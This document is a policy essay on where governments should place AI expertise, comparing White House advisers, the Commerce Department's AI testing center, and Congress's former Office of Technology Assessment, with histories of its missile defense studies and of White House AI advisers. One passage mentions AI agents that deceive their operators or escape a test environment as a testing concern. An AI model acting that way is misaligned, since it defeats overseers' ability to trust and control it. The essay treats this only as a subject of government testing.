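# Where governments should place technical AI expertise: in agencies or with central advisers

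## Where experts can sit in a government, and how to judge the choice

In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from the Commerce Department's AI testing center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which drew on a report in the technology news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that politics or deference to the industry would influence the testers' findings.

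Governments have long needed specialists for matters that elected leaders cannot judge alone. They have placed them beside the president or prime minister, in bodies that serve the legislature, and inside the departments that buy and regulate. Advanced AI complicates the choice because a few companies build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and employ many of the people who understand them best. The American testing center is one attempt to give the government more of that expertise. It opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took a longer name with the abbreviation CAISSI in 2026. It helps with pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release.

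### The possible places

A central adviser is an expert or small office that reports to the head of government and runs no program of its own. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is an example. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is one of the two officials due to supervise the relocated testers. A special envoy represents a government on one subject, usually abroad and for a limited time. A legislative assessment office is a permanent expert body that works for the legislature. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995.

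The other places are inside line agencies, the departments and regulators that carry out a program or apply a law. A specialist whom such an agency employs to work on its cases is an embedded expert. Embedded experts may form a unit of their own, as at CAISI, or work on a regulator's staff alongside its lawyers and inspectors. A government can also give each department one senior adviser, as the US has done with chief AI officers. Countries and statutes differ, but the usual terms are these:

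| Place | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it may see | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central adviser | The president or prime minister; the US Senate confirms some | The same leader, at will | Whatever departments and firms pass up, secret material included | Nothing binding; it drafts, coordinates and recommends |
| Special envoy | The leader or the foreign minister | The same person; the post can also lapse | Diplomatic reporting, and what other governments and firms share | Negotiating positions, within instructions |
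| Legislative assessment office | A board of legislators picks the director, who hires the staff | The board; the legislature can also cut off the money | Published research, and what agencies and firms hand over | Nothing binding; it sets out options |
| Unit in a line agency | The department's leadership picks the director; staff come through government hiring | The department's leadership or the president; ordinary staff usually have more protection | Unreleased models and company data, under agreements with firms | How to test and what to report; the department holds any legal powers |
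| Regulator's own staff | The regulator | The regulator, under civil-service rules | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Findings in a case, and approvals where the law delegates them |
| One adviser per department | The department's head | The department's head | The department's own systems, contracts and plans | Often, how the department buys and uses AI |

A central unit's influence in practice can differ from its formal powers. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, explains that a White House unit cannot regulate directly, for constitutional reasons, and cannot make independent agencies follow its guidance. Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had given frontier developers until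 December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline may not be legally binding, but a company that wants the president's goodwill may comply anyway.

### What the experts are for

Judging whether a model is dangerous takes several kinds of expertise. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for AI regulation in October 2026, and a committee aide explained its testing provisions in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The aide said that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might take national security expertise, whereas outside testers might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Weapons knowledge is largely restricted to people with security clearances, while companies and research groups hold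 most of the knowledge about deceptive agents, so an office with good access to weapons scientists may still be badly placed to study deception.

Then the government must decide whether to restrict the model. *I Want My OTA* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, describes one of the draft bills that AI companies' lobbyists have been offering Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because an expert would have to estimate the risk and say what "imminent" means for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and the company would have most of the data.

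A wider decision is what to require of developers in general, both through new standards and audits and through existing law. In a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, Sitaraman and Eyre listed regulators of consumer products, lending and employment whose existing powers cover AI. These regulators face technical questions, such as how a firm gathered a large dataset or whether its engineers could correct an algorithm's bias. Sitaraman and Eyre concluded that almost every agency needs some expertise of its own.

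Their conclusion rests partly on purchasing. In a 2020 study they cite, 64 of 142 non-military federal agencies had experimented with algorithms, and in-house knowledge can help an agency decide not to automate something at all. A brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also recommends that agencies hire people who know which systems to buy and how to fit them into government work (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, March 2026). Purchasing is so far a reason to spread experts across agencies, but testing for dangerous abilities favors a concentrated team because it needs scarce experts, secure computers and close dealings with a handful of firms.

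### Capture, turnover, information quality and influence

Capture means steering public decisions away from the public interest and toward a private one. Its crude form relies on bribes, favors or the hope of a job. Information capture can happen without these, when officials depend on the firms they regulate for data and analysis and come to see the problem as the firms do. AI offers many opportunities for this. Safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). That is an overstatement, since government centers test models too. But CAISI gets access to the companies through voluntary agreements, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency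 reaches only as far as the companies allow.

An agency's dependence on a firm's data can lead to capture but doesn't prove that it happened. Better evidence would be a test report that officials softened after the company objected without offering new data, or a series of decisions that favored firms when the agency's own measurements supported the opposite. Staff leaving for industry jobs is weaker evidence, because that also happens at agencies that haven't been captured.

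Politicization is a different fault from capture by companies. It means choosing, silencing or removing experts according to their political loyalty. Critics of the White House plan fear both, and it matters which fear is right because the remedies can conflict. A law that shields testers from politicians doesn't make them less dependent on companies, and it may block the one person able to overrule a captured agency. The symptoms can also look alike. ABC News reported that CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026 and that Congress began asking why in August. The halt might suit a company whose model did badly or an administration that wants no alarming news, or it might have a more ordinary cause. One would have to know who asked for it. Trump's opponents aren't the only people who worry about politicization. Salvador and colleagues want a statute for CAISI partly to stop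 a future administration from assigning it diversity initiatives.

Turnover covers how often experts and their leaders leave, and what the body loses when they do. Staff lists and the number of months that leadership posts stay vacant show the rate. The loss is harder to establish, but signs could include abandoned lines of testing or newcomers having to rebuild working relations with a company from nothing. Lower pay than in industry is an obvious cause of turnover. In 2025 the maximum salary was $195,200 on the general US federal pay scale and $250,600 on the executive scale, while Salvador and colleagues put the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000.

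Some turnover is deliberate. The US Digital Service, a team that the government set up in 2014 to improve its websites and software, hired technologists for two years with a possible extension to four. The Special Competitive Studies Project weighed the tradeoffs between rotating fellows and permanent staff. Rotating fellows bring current knowledge, but what they learn about the institution leaves with them, and they may return to a competitor of the firm whose secrets they have read. Permanent staff retain institutional knowledge and have fewer conflicts of interest, though they too may hope for a later job in industry, and they can lose touch with what companies are doing. Either kind of staff can work in a White House office or in a department, so a high departure rate may reflect the terms of hiring more than the placement.

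Information quality covers whether advice is accurate, timely, open to checking and based on direct access to the technology. Access is the easiest to verify, because the experts either ran the unreleased model or read the company's summary of it. Timeliness can be judged by comparing dates, and advice is open to checking only if someone outside the office can see the methods. Accuracy takes the longest to judge, and is easy to overestimate in hindsight. Salvador and colleagues argue that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen AI's present energy shortage years ahead. They may be right, but a fair test would also count the forecasts such an office would have got wrong.

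Advice has influence when it changes a decision, not merely when a leader requests it or an office publishes it. The best evidence is a record of what the decision-maker intended before receiving the advice and did afterward. A quotation in a speech is weak evidence, since politicians also quote experts who already agree with them.

There is some reason to expect these goods to conflict. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by the science policy specialist Erica Goldman, discusses research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard. They found that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient (it bears on a question decision-makers currently face), credible, and legitimate (the parties accept the process as fair), and that most efforts to increase one of these qualities reduce the others. If that holds for AI, experts who move closer to the president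 will make their advice more salient but probably less trusted.

### Who argues for what

The case for central placement rests on speed, coordination and access to the leader. The White House official said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decision-making on AI. The plan also extended an existing arrangement. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. Some supporters expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The Special Competitive Studies Project argued that a White House office would be more neutral in disputes between departments and, because it can't regulate, would leave the rules to agencies that know their sectors.

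Advisers can be close to the president without having technical knowledge. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by training, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. A group like this needs access to testers, because otherwise the companies it consults would be its best-informed sources.

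Advocates of agency placement want access, institutional memory and legal authority in the same agency. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give CAISI a legal basis within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte thought even that was too little and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the bill's cap on technical experts, but he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Cantwell's plan would also build on NIST, which would set standards for frontier models, while government and third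 parties would test the models continuously.

Three other bills go beyond testing and would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues reported. They are the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The usual objection to putting a new office in an old department is that the department will make it conform to existing habits and other departments will stop treating it as neutral. The Special Competitive Studies Project raised this objection in 2023, and the White House's complaint about Commerce is similar.

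Supporters of a separate body put independence first. In late October 2026, Beyer, Obernolte and three other representatives introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, a successor to the Office of Technology Assessment. Mark Takano, one of the five, said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). They worry that legislators otherwise learn about technology from the executive, which has its own priorities, or from companies with something to sell. Obernolte and Beyer each also back a body in the Commerce Department. The two ideas need not compete, because helping Congress write a law is a different job from applying it.

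A bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would separate AI expertise in another way, by creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would have complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure and could grant or refuse permits for advanced work (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). It would not share Commerce's other missions, but it would still be subject to the president, who would choose its secretary.

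Hybrids keep the testers in an agency and give them a way to inform senior leaders. Salvador and colleagues would leave CAISI at NIST, with its own statute and $50 million to $100 million a year. It would send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the president's national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, cabinet secretaries and leaders of congressional committees. Sitaraman and Eyre started with a central body instead. They proposed that the president create a central AI service to support agencies with specialists, and that Congress add a Senate-confirmed technology administrator to oversee all the government's technology offices. The quarterly report would be useful only if busy people read it. Specialists on loan would be present when an agency makes decisions, but it is less clear who would remember what they had learned once the loan ended.

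## The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often got their technical advice on a program from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Other members wanted expertise that didn't answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's warning that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early indications of the likely benefits and harms of new technology.

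### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with each chamber's members split equally between the two parties. The board hired the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which on a full board required at least one vote from each party.

Most studies began with a request from a committee. A committee's chair, the board or the director could request one, but an ordinary member could not order a full assessment. The chair and the senior minority member usually asked together, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Michael Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a hostile account for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the office's staff proposing topics to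 committee aides, who then "requested" them. Aides to the board's members settled most disagreements before board meetings, which averaged less than an hour.

After the board approved a study, a small team planned it and contracted out large parts to academics and companies. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labor and consumer groups usually met three times to criticize the work, and as many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and the board then had to approve the report, which compared options and their likely effects without recommending one. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, put the average assessment time at 18 months. In the early 1980s the average cost was about $500,000.

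From 1985 Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, though contractors and temporary employees brought the total to around 200 in the later years. Appropriations rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. OTA produced nearly 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

This arrangement dealt with part of the tradeoff between permanent and rotating experts, because the permanent staff knew Congress and consulted outsiders who knew the technology, as many as 1,500 in some years. The board that oversaw the office also had long-serving members. Senators Edward Kennedy and Ernest Hollings attended its first meeting in 1973 and were still members at its last in October 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

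### The missile defense studies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defenses that could eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about the program, so it hired Ashton Carter to study the proposed space weapons. Carter, a former OTA employee who later became secretary of defense, was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That November Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish the results in time for a hearing.

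In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". Much of the argument concerned how the Soviet Union could respond. Lasers and particle beams would have to hit a missile while its engines were burning. The American MX missile's engines burned for three minutes, until it was 200 kilometers up. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size, carrying 25 percent less payload, could burn out in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometers, inside the atmosphere, where some of the beams could not reach it. With this modest loss of payload, the attacker could take away most of the defender's time.

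The Pentagon asked OTA in June 1984 to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". SDI's own study team and scientists at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote detailed technical criticisms. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outsiders to review the paper: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former Pentagon official. They commended it and advised keeping it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense. Carter's acknowledgments also thank Kent for helping with the research, so the choice of referees was poor, whatever the merits of the paper.

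Critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. An Army official had read the draft and warned that it contained sensitive material, but nobody formally cleared it for publication. OTA's board hadn't approved it either. Background papers didn't need approval, and this one had cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican board member, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Another Republican on the board, Ted Stevens, had already warned that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

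In a spending law for fiscal 1986, Congress responded by ordering another OTA study, on whether a missile defense could function and survive an attack. Lawmakers specifically asked about the system's software. This time the advisory panel included O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, who had become SDI's chief scientist by the time the public version of the study appeared.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that a first version of the missile defense system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. The analysts were particularly worried about software, because large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and repeated correction, whereas a missile defense would have to work in its first real battle. They saw a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", which they defined as a loss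 of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. SDI officials replied in the same report that the problem was manageable and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely. The analysts also found that neither the SDI program nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable weapons in space. OTA gave Congress options ranging from accepting the administration's schedule to returning to the research program that preceded SDI, but did not recommend any of them.

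Congress received the classified version in August 1987, but negotiations with the Pentagon delayed the public version until May 1988. The Pentagon refused to release three chapters on countermeasures and survival, so OTA could print only their main conclusions. The press made the findings sound stronger than they were. OTA had described the chance of failure as large enough to take seriously, but the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* presented failure as likely.

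It is hard to show that the study changed a decision. Congress cut Reagan's SDI request for fiscal 1987 from $5.35 billion to $3.5 billion in October 1986, ten months before it received the report. Carter's paper may have contributed to the cut, along with the deficit and much other criticism. The defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. By then the government had spent more than $30 billion, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report from Congress's auditors.

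OTA's less famous work provides better evidence of its influence. During the 1995 debate over closing the office, Senator Charles Grassley said its studies had shown that Medicare could save money by covering pneumonia vaccines and Pap smears, and that Congress had then passed both proposals. He also credited OTA with saving $368 million on Social Security computers and helping to save $60 billion on synthetic fuels. Grassley was trying to save the office and had every reason to be generous, and $60 billion is surely too much to credit to one adviser. The Medicare cases are more convincing because the analysis addressed a specific choice and a law followed.

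### Serving both parties

OTA may have been cautious about recommendations in order to survive. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, published the year after OTA closed, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the structure around experts shapes how political they become. A presidential adviser serves one person and gains by helping that person win. A congressional office serves members of both parties in two chambers, and any of them may have power over its budget after the next election. Taking sides would alienate members whose support it will need later, so its safest course is to stay neutral, whatever its staff privately believe. If Bimber is right, Congress can produce less partisan expertise than the White House, even though Congress itself is intensely partisan.

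An evenly split board evidently wasn't enough to make OTA consistently neutral, which also took complaints from legislators and a director who heeded them. The board had the same even split in the 1970s, yet Representative Marjorie Holt resigned from it in 1977, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. Legislators then accused the second director, Russell Peterson, of favoring long-range studies over the needs of committees. Gibbons, who took over in 1979, stayed closer to what committees wanted and avoided firm positions. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that in 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks described OTA as "highly credible" to members of both parties.

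Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argued that tight congressional control had made OTA an information agency that answered requests, although it was originally conceived as something closer to an independent early-warning system. The drawback of relying on requests is that a committee that wants help with a current bill is unlikely to ask about a technology that nobody in Congress has heard of.

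The charge of bias was most serious over missile defense, but the 1984 dispute supports Bimber more than it first appears to. It began over a paper that had bypassed the bipartisan board, and one of Warner's main remedies was to require the board to approve every publication. Warner also complained that critics of SDI outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one on the panel for the next missile defense study. If that count is right, the board's bipartisan makeup didn't ensure balanced panels. But a headcount is a weak test of bias on a technical question, since most experts may be skeptical for good reasons.

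The complaint that OTA was slow is harder to dismiss. An 18-month study can use up most of a two-year Congress. The second missile defense study was made public nearly two and a half years after the law ordering it, though the Pentagon's security review caused at least seven months of the delay. OTA did have quicker products. Its staff testified and gave briefings while studies were under way, and Carter's paper, the one that caused the most trouble, came out about five months after the senators asked for it.

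Critics' main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated work that the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies or the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do. Grassley replied that only 4 percent of the auditor's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, against 58 percent at OTA, and that the auditors had relied on OTA for the technical parts of their own studies. Later research also suggests that OTA was hard to replace. According to Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, committees that had relied on OTA have since been unable to attract the same level of experts from research organizations to their hearings. But Congress also cut House committee staff by a third between 1994 and 1996, which may be part of the reason.

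### The closure

Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising to cut committee staff by a third. The new speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate a congressional agency to justify deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA was an easy choice because it took less than 1 percent of the legislative budget and its main clients were committees that were also losing staff. Graves and Schuman acknowledge that Republicans resented OTA's missile defense work and suspected its staff of leaning left, but they consider the symbolism of the cut far more important. David Mason's testimony for the Heritage Foundation supports their view. He praised OTA's "good work and useful work" but urged Congress to abolish it.

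Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, gives more weight to the old quarrel. Morgan told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that the office got into trouble partly through highly visible work on subjects like Star Wars. That may explain some Republicans' opposition, but Hatch and Stevens, who had been so alarmed in 1984, both backed amendments to save the office. Every member of its board defended it publicly, but the Democratic senator Harry Reid called it "a luxury". A plan to move its work into the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

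This is consistent with Bimber's theory, which explains why OTA became neutral but doesn't claim that neutrality would save it. Neutrality may even have made the office easier to cut. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that because OTA presented itself as a source of objective information, its defenders struggled to say what set it apart from the Congressional Research Service. Bimber also noted, in a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, that OTA's role in making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, supplies cost estimates that the budget process requires, whereas Congress could stop requesting technology assessments without changing how it passed a bill.

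### The Government Accountability Office's team

In 2002, Congress began asking its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do technology assessments. GAO had produced 16 by 2019, when it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts and plans to grow to 140. In September 2025, GAO counted close to 40 assessments since the team began. The team also publishes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents, and advises members of Congress and their staff directly.

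GAO's two-page explainers give a member the basics before a hearing faster than OTA's reports did, but they can't replace a full assessment. GAO has also made foresight a regular duty. In November 2024 it published the first of a planned annual series on technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. OTA depended more on committees' requests, although its larger studies examined future technologies in greater depth. Graves and Schuman praised the GAO team's competence but worried that GAO's bureaucracy and culture would hamper it. They proposed keeping the team for work on federal programs and spending and creating a smaller, nimbler office to look further ahead.

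It is less clear whether GAO's technology team is more independent than OTA was. GAO does audits that Congress needs, which should make it harder to abolish than OTA. But the team has no bipartisan board of its own, and it can suffer in fights unrelated to technology. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 percent. Its head, Gene Dodaro, warned that this would cut staff by 63 percent and reduce investment in science and technology. The final law in November instead raised total legislative branch spending by 5.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Schuman told Duffany that many members were more worried about whether GAO could stay independent of the White House after Dodaro's retirement.

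Members of Congress may also want personal advice from experts, which no report can give them. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found demand for more of this advice and a "modest gap" in helping members find experts, the American Institute of Physics reported. OTA's staff had filled some of that gap by acting almost as shared staff for the committees.

### Attempts at revival

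Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving OTA requires only money and a new board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the final law left it out. More than thirty House Democrats asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026. That would have paid for a small start, since OTA's last full budget was more than three times as large, even before adjusting for inflation. Duffany reported in late 2025 that the appropriation was still zero.

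Several bills would also have updated the office and renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology. The 2019 House version had 51 cosponsors, only one of them a Republican. Later House versions had 31 and then 11, all Democrats. In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis twice introduced a companion bill with a Democrat, but his staff said there were no plans to sponsor another in the Congress that began in 2025. Obernolte is the only Republican among the five representatives who introduced the October 2026 bill. OTA's history suggests that bipartisan support matters more to a legislative assessment office than the size of its first budget, and a single Republican sponsor offers little protection.

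### What such an office could do about frontier AI

A revived OTA would have considerable legal power to obtain information. Executive agencies must supply the data and technical help it requests, so it could ask CAISI for test results, although CAISI's agreements with companies might limit what it could share. The board could subpoena a company's internal safety evaluations, but its power to demand "books, papers, and documents" might not cover an unreleased model. Even if it did, OTA would probably have to hire outsiders to test the model, because the 1972 act forbids it to operate laboratories or test facilities.

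This would matter less for some questions. Carter had full access to classified information about missile defense but decided that an unclassified account was entirely adequate, because the main judgments rested on well-known physics and the general properties of the weapons. OTA's later warning about software likewise relied on experience with other large systems. An office today could use published research and released models to study whether any available test can rule out a dangerous ability, or what outside auditors would need to see. It could not judge in the same way whether a particular new model would help someone build a biological weapon, because no well-established theory predicts that and someone has to test the model.

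A company can release several generations of AI models in the 18 months a full assessment would take, so the office's report on any one model would arrive too late. Full assessments would work better for testing methods and regulatory options, which change more slowly.

Such an office may be most useful for examining the government's own testers. Its staff could look for questions that CAISI had failed to ask, as OTA did with SDI. They could also request the reports that CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 and explain them to Congress. This would answer Bartlett's 1963 complaint, because legislators would no longer depend on the people running a program to tell them how well it worked. But if a company had shown CAISI only part of what it knew, the congressional staff would lack the same information unless their board was willing to use its subpoena power.

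## Science and AI advisers in the White House

The White House closed the President's Science Advisory Committee 22 years before Congress closed OTA. President Dwight Eisenhower had set up the committee in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were eminent scientists who kept their jobs at universities and companies and met in Washington for about two days a month. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy added a permanent staff, the Office of Science and Technology, under the president's science adviser.

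### Nixon's abolition and the 1976 law

Some members of the science advisory committee came into conflict with President Richard Nixon when they disagreed with him in public. Nixon wanted the government to help pay for a supersonic airliner, and in 1969 his science adviser asked the physicist Richard Garwin, a committee member, to lead a review of it. Garwin's panel recommended ending federal support, but the administration kept the report confidential and continued to ask Congress for money. In 1970 Garwin testified against the aircraft. He used only public information, and estimated that one of the airliners would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Other scientists who had served on the committee publicly opposed Nixon's plans for missile defense.

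In early 1973, after winning reelection, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and didn't replace them. He abolished the Office of Science and Technology through a reorganization plan, which took effect because neither chamber of Congress objected within 60 days. The director of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, became science adviser on top of his existing job. Nixon said he was streamlining the White House, while many scientists thought he was punishing dissent. He may have been doing both. Nearly two years had passed since the vote on the airliner, so it seems unlikely that he acted only to avenge Garwin's testimony.

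In 1976 Congress, with President Gerald Ford's support, created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Abolishing it now would take another act of Congress, because the president's power to reorganize the executive branch by plan lapsed in 1984. The director needs Senate confirmation, as did the director of the office Nixon abolished.

The law did not require a president to consult the office or to fill its top post promptly. Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, learned of the 1983 missile defense announcement only days before the speech. In Trump's first term, OSTP had no confirmed director for almost two years. The outside committee never regained permanent status. Since 1990, presidents have created its successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), by executive order, and each president can pick new members or let it lapse.

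The airliner dispute also helped settle how much of this advice the public may see. Campaigners sued for Garwin's report, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act covered the science office, because it evaluated federal programs as well as advising the president. The administration then released the report. The act also applies to OSTP, although OSTP can still withhold much of its internal advice. The act doesn't cover the president's personal staff, such as the chief of staff.

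### David Sacks, the part-time czar

In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his AI and crypto czar. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on a subject across departments. Sacks became a special government employee, a category meant for temporary experts. Fortune (2024) reported that this status limited him to 130 days of work a year and did not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets. He would still have to stay out of matters that could affect them.

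The 130-day limit for special government employees applies to any period of 365 days. According to a letter from Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), a day counts if the employee receives government pay for it or does more than minimal work. Unlike ordinary officials, these employees may also take private pay for time they spend working for the government.

Sacks reportedly wanted a part-time role. Another letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, cites reports that the job shrank because he didn't want to divest from his firm, Craft Ventures, or take a full-time post that required formal confirmation. He said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Half of a normal working year is about 130 days, which was his limit, so a long policy call on one of his California days would have counted against a limit he already expected to reach. In September 2025, Elizabeth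 Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other Democratic or allied legislators began investigating whether he had exceeded it, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), published by Warren's office. The Daily Beast reported the administration's view that the 130 days need not be consecutive. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but it doesn't establish how many days he had worked.

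The White House also exempted Sacks from part of the conflict-of-interest rules. A waiver dated March 5, 2025, obtained by The Lever, let him work on "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In ethics law, this phrase means policies that affect a whole industry rather than a contract or case involving a named company. A second waiver, in June, covered AI. Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported that, according to the documents, Sacks had given up his investments in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in companies with some involvement in AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the result "basically carte blanche" to influence policy that could greatly affect his own finances.

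Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, reports that a person close to Sacks defended him by saying he had begun selling his interests in about 90 venture funds and that Craft had to take every AI or crypto deal to the White House ethics committee. Sacks himself dismissed a New York Times investigation of his interests as a "nothing burger" and said he had refuted its accusations before publication. The sales count in his favor, especially the sale of his xAI stake, since federal policy could directly help or hurt that company. They are less reassuring about the industry-wide policy that the waivers allowed him to work on, because an investor with 400 AI-related holdings gains if the government regulates the whole industry lightly.

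Garwin had an outside job too, and it made him more independent because Nixon couldn't threaten his livelihood. Part-time advisers may find it easier to contradict a president, but they are also more exposed to private interests. The seriousness of that exposure depends on where the rest of their income comes from.

### Krishnan, Wiles and Clayton

Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of PCAST the same week. He said he had used up his 130 days, but Bankless doubted that this was the only reason he left, in *Clock Expires on David Sacks as Trump's AI and Crypto Czar*. Three other people then became, in succession, the most prominent White House figure on AI. The table also includes Kratsios for comparison.

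| Person | Role | Start | End | Time in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, part-time | January 2025 | March 2026 | About 14 months |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | January 2025 | End of June 2026 | About 17 months |
| Susie Wiles | Informal coordinator of AI policy, while chief of staff | Spring 2026 | November 2026 | About 8 months |
| Jay Clayton | AI czar, while director of national intelligence | October 2026 | Still in post in early December 2026 | 2 months so far |
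| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP, confirmed by the Senate | March 2025 | Still in post in early December 2026 | 20 months so far |

Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest investment firms. The South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that he gave no reason for leaving and planned to set up an outside institution to work on AI policy. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, would continue the two men's work inside the White House, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

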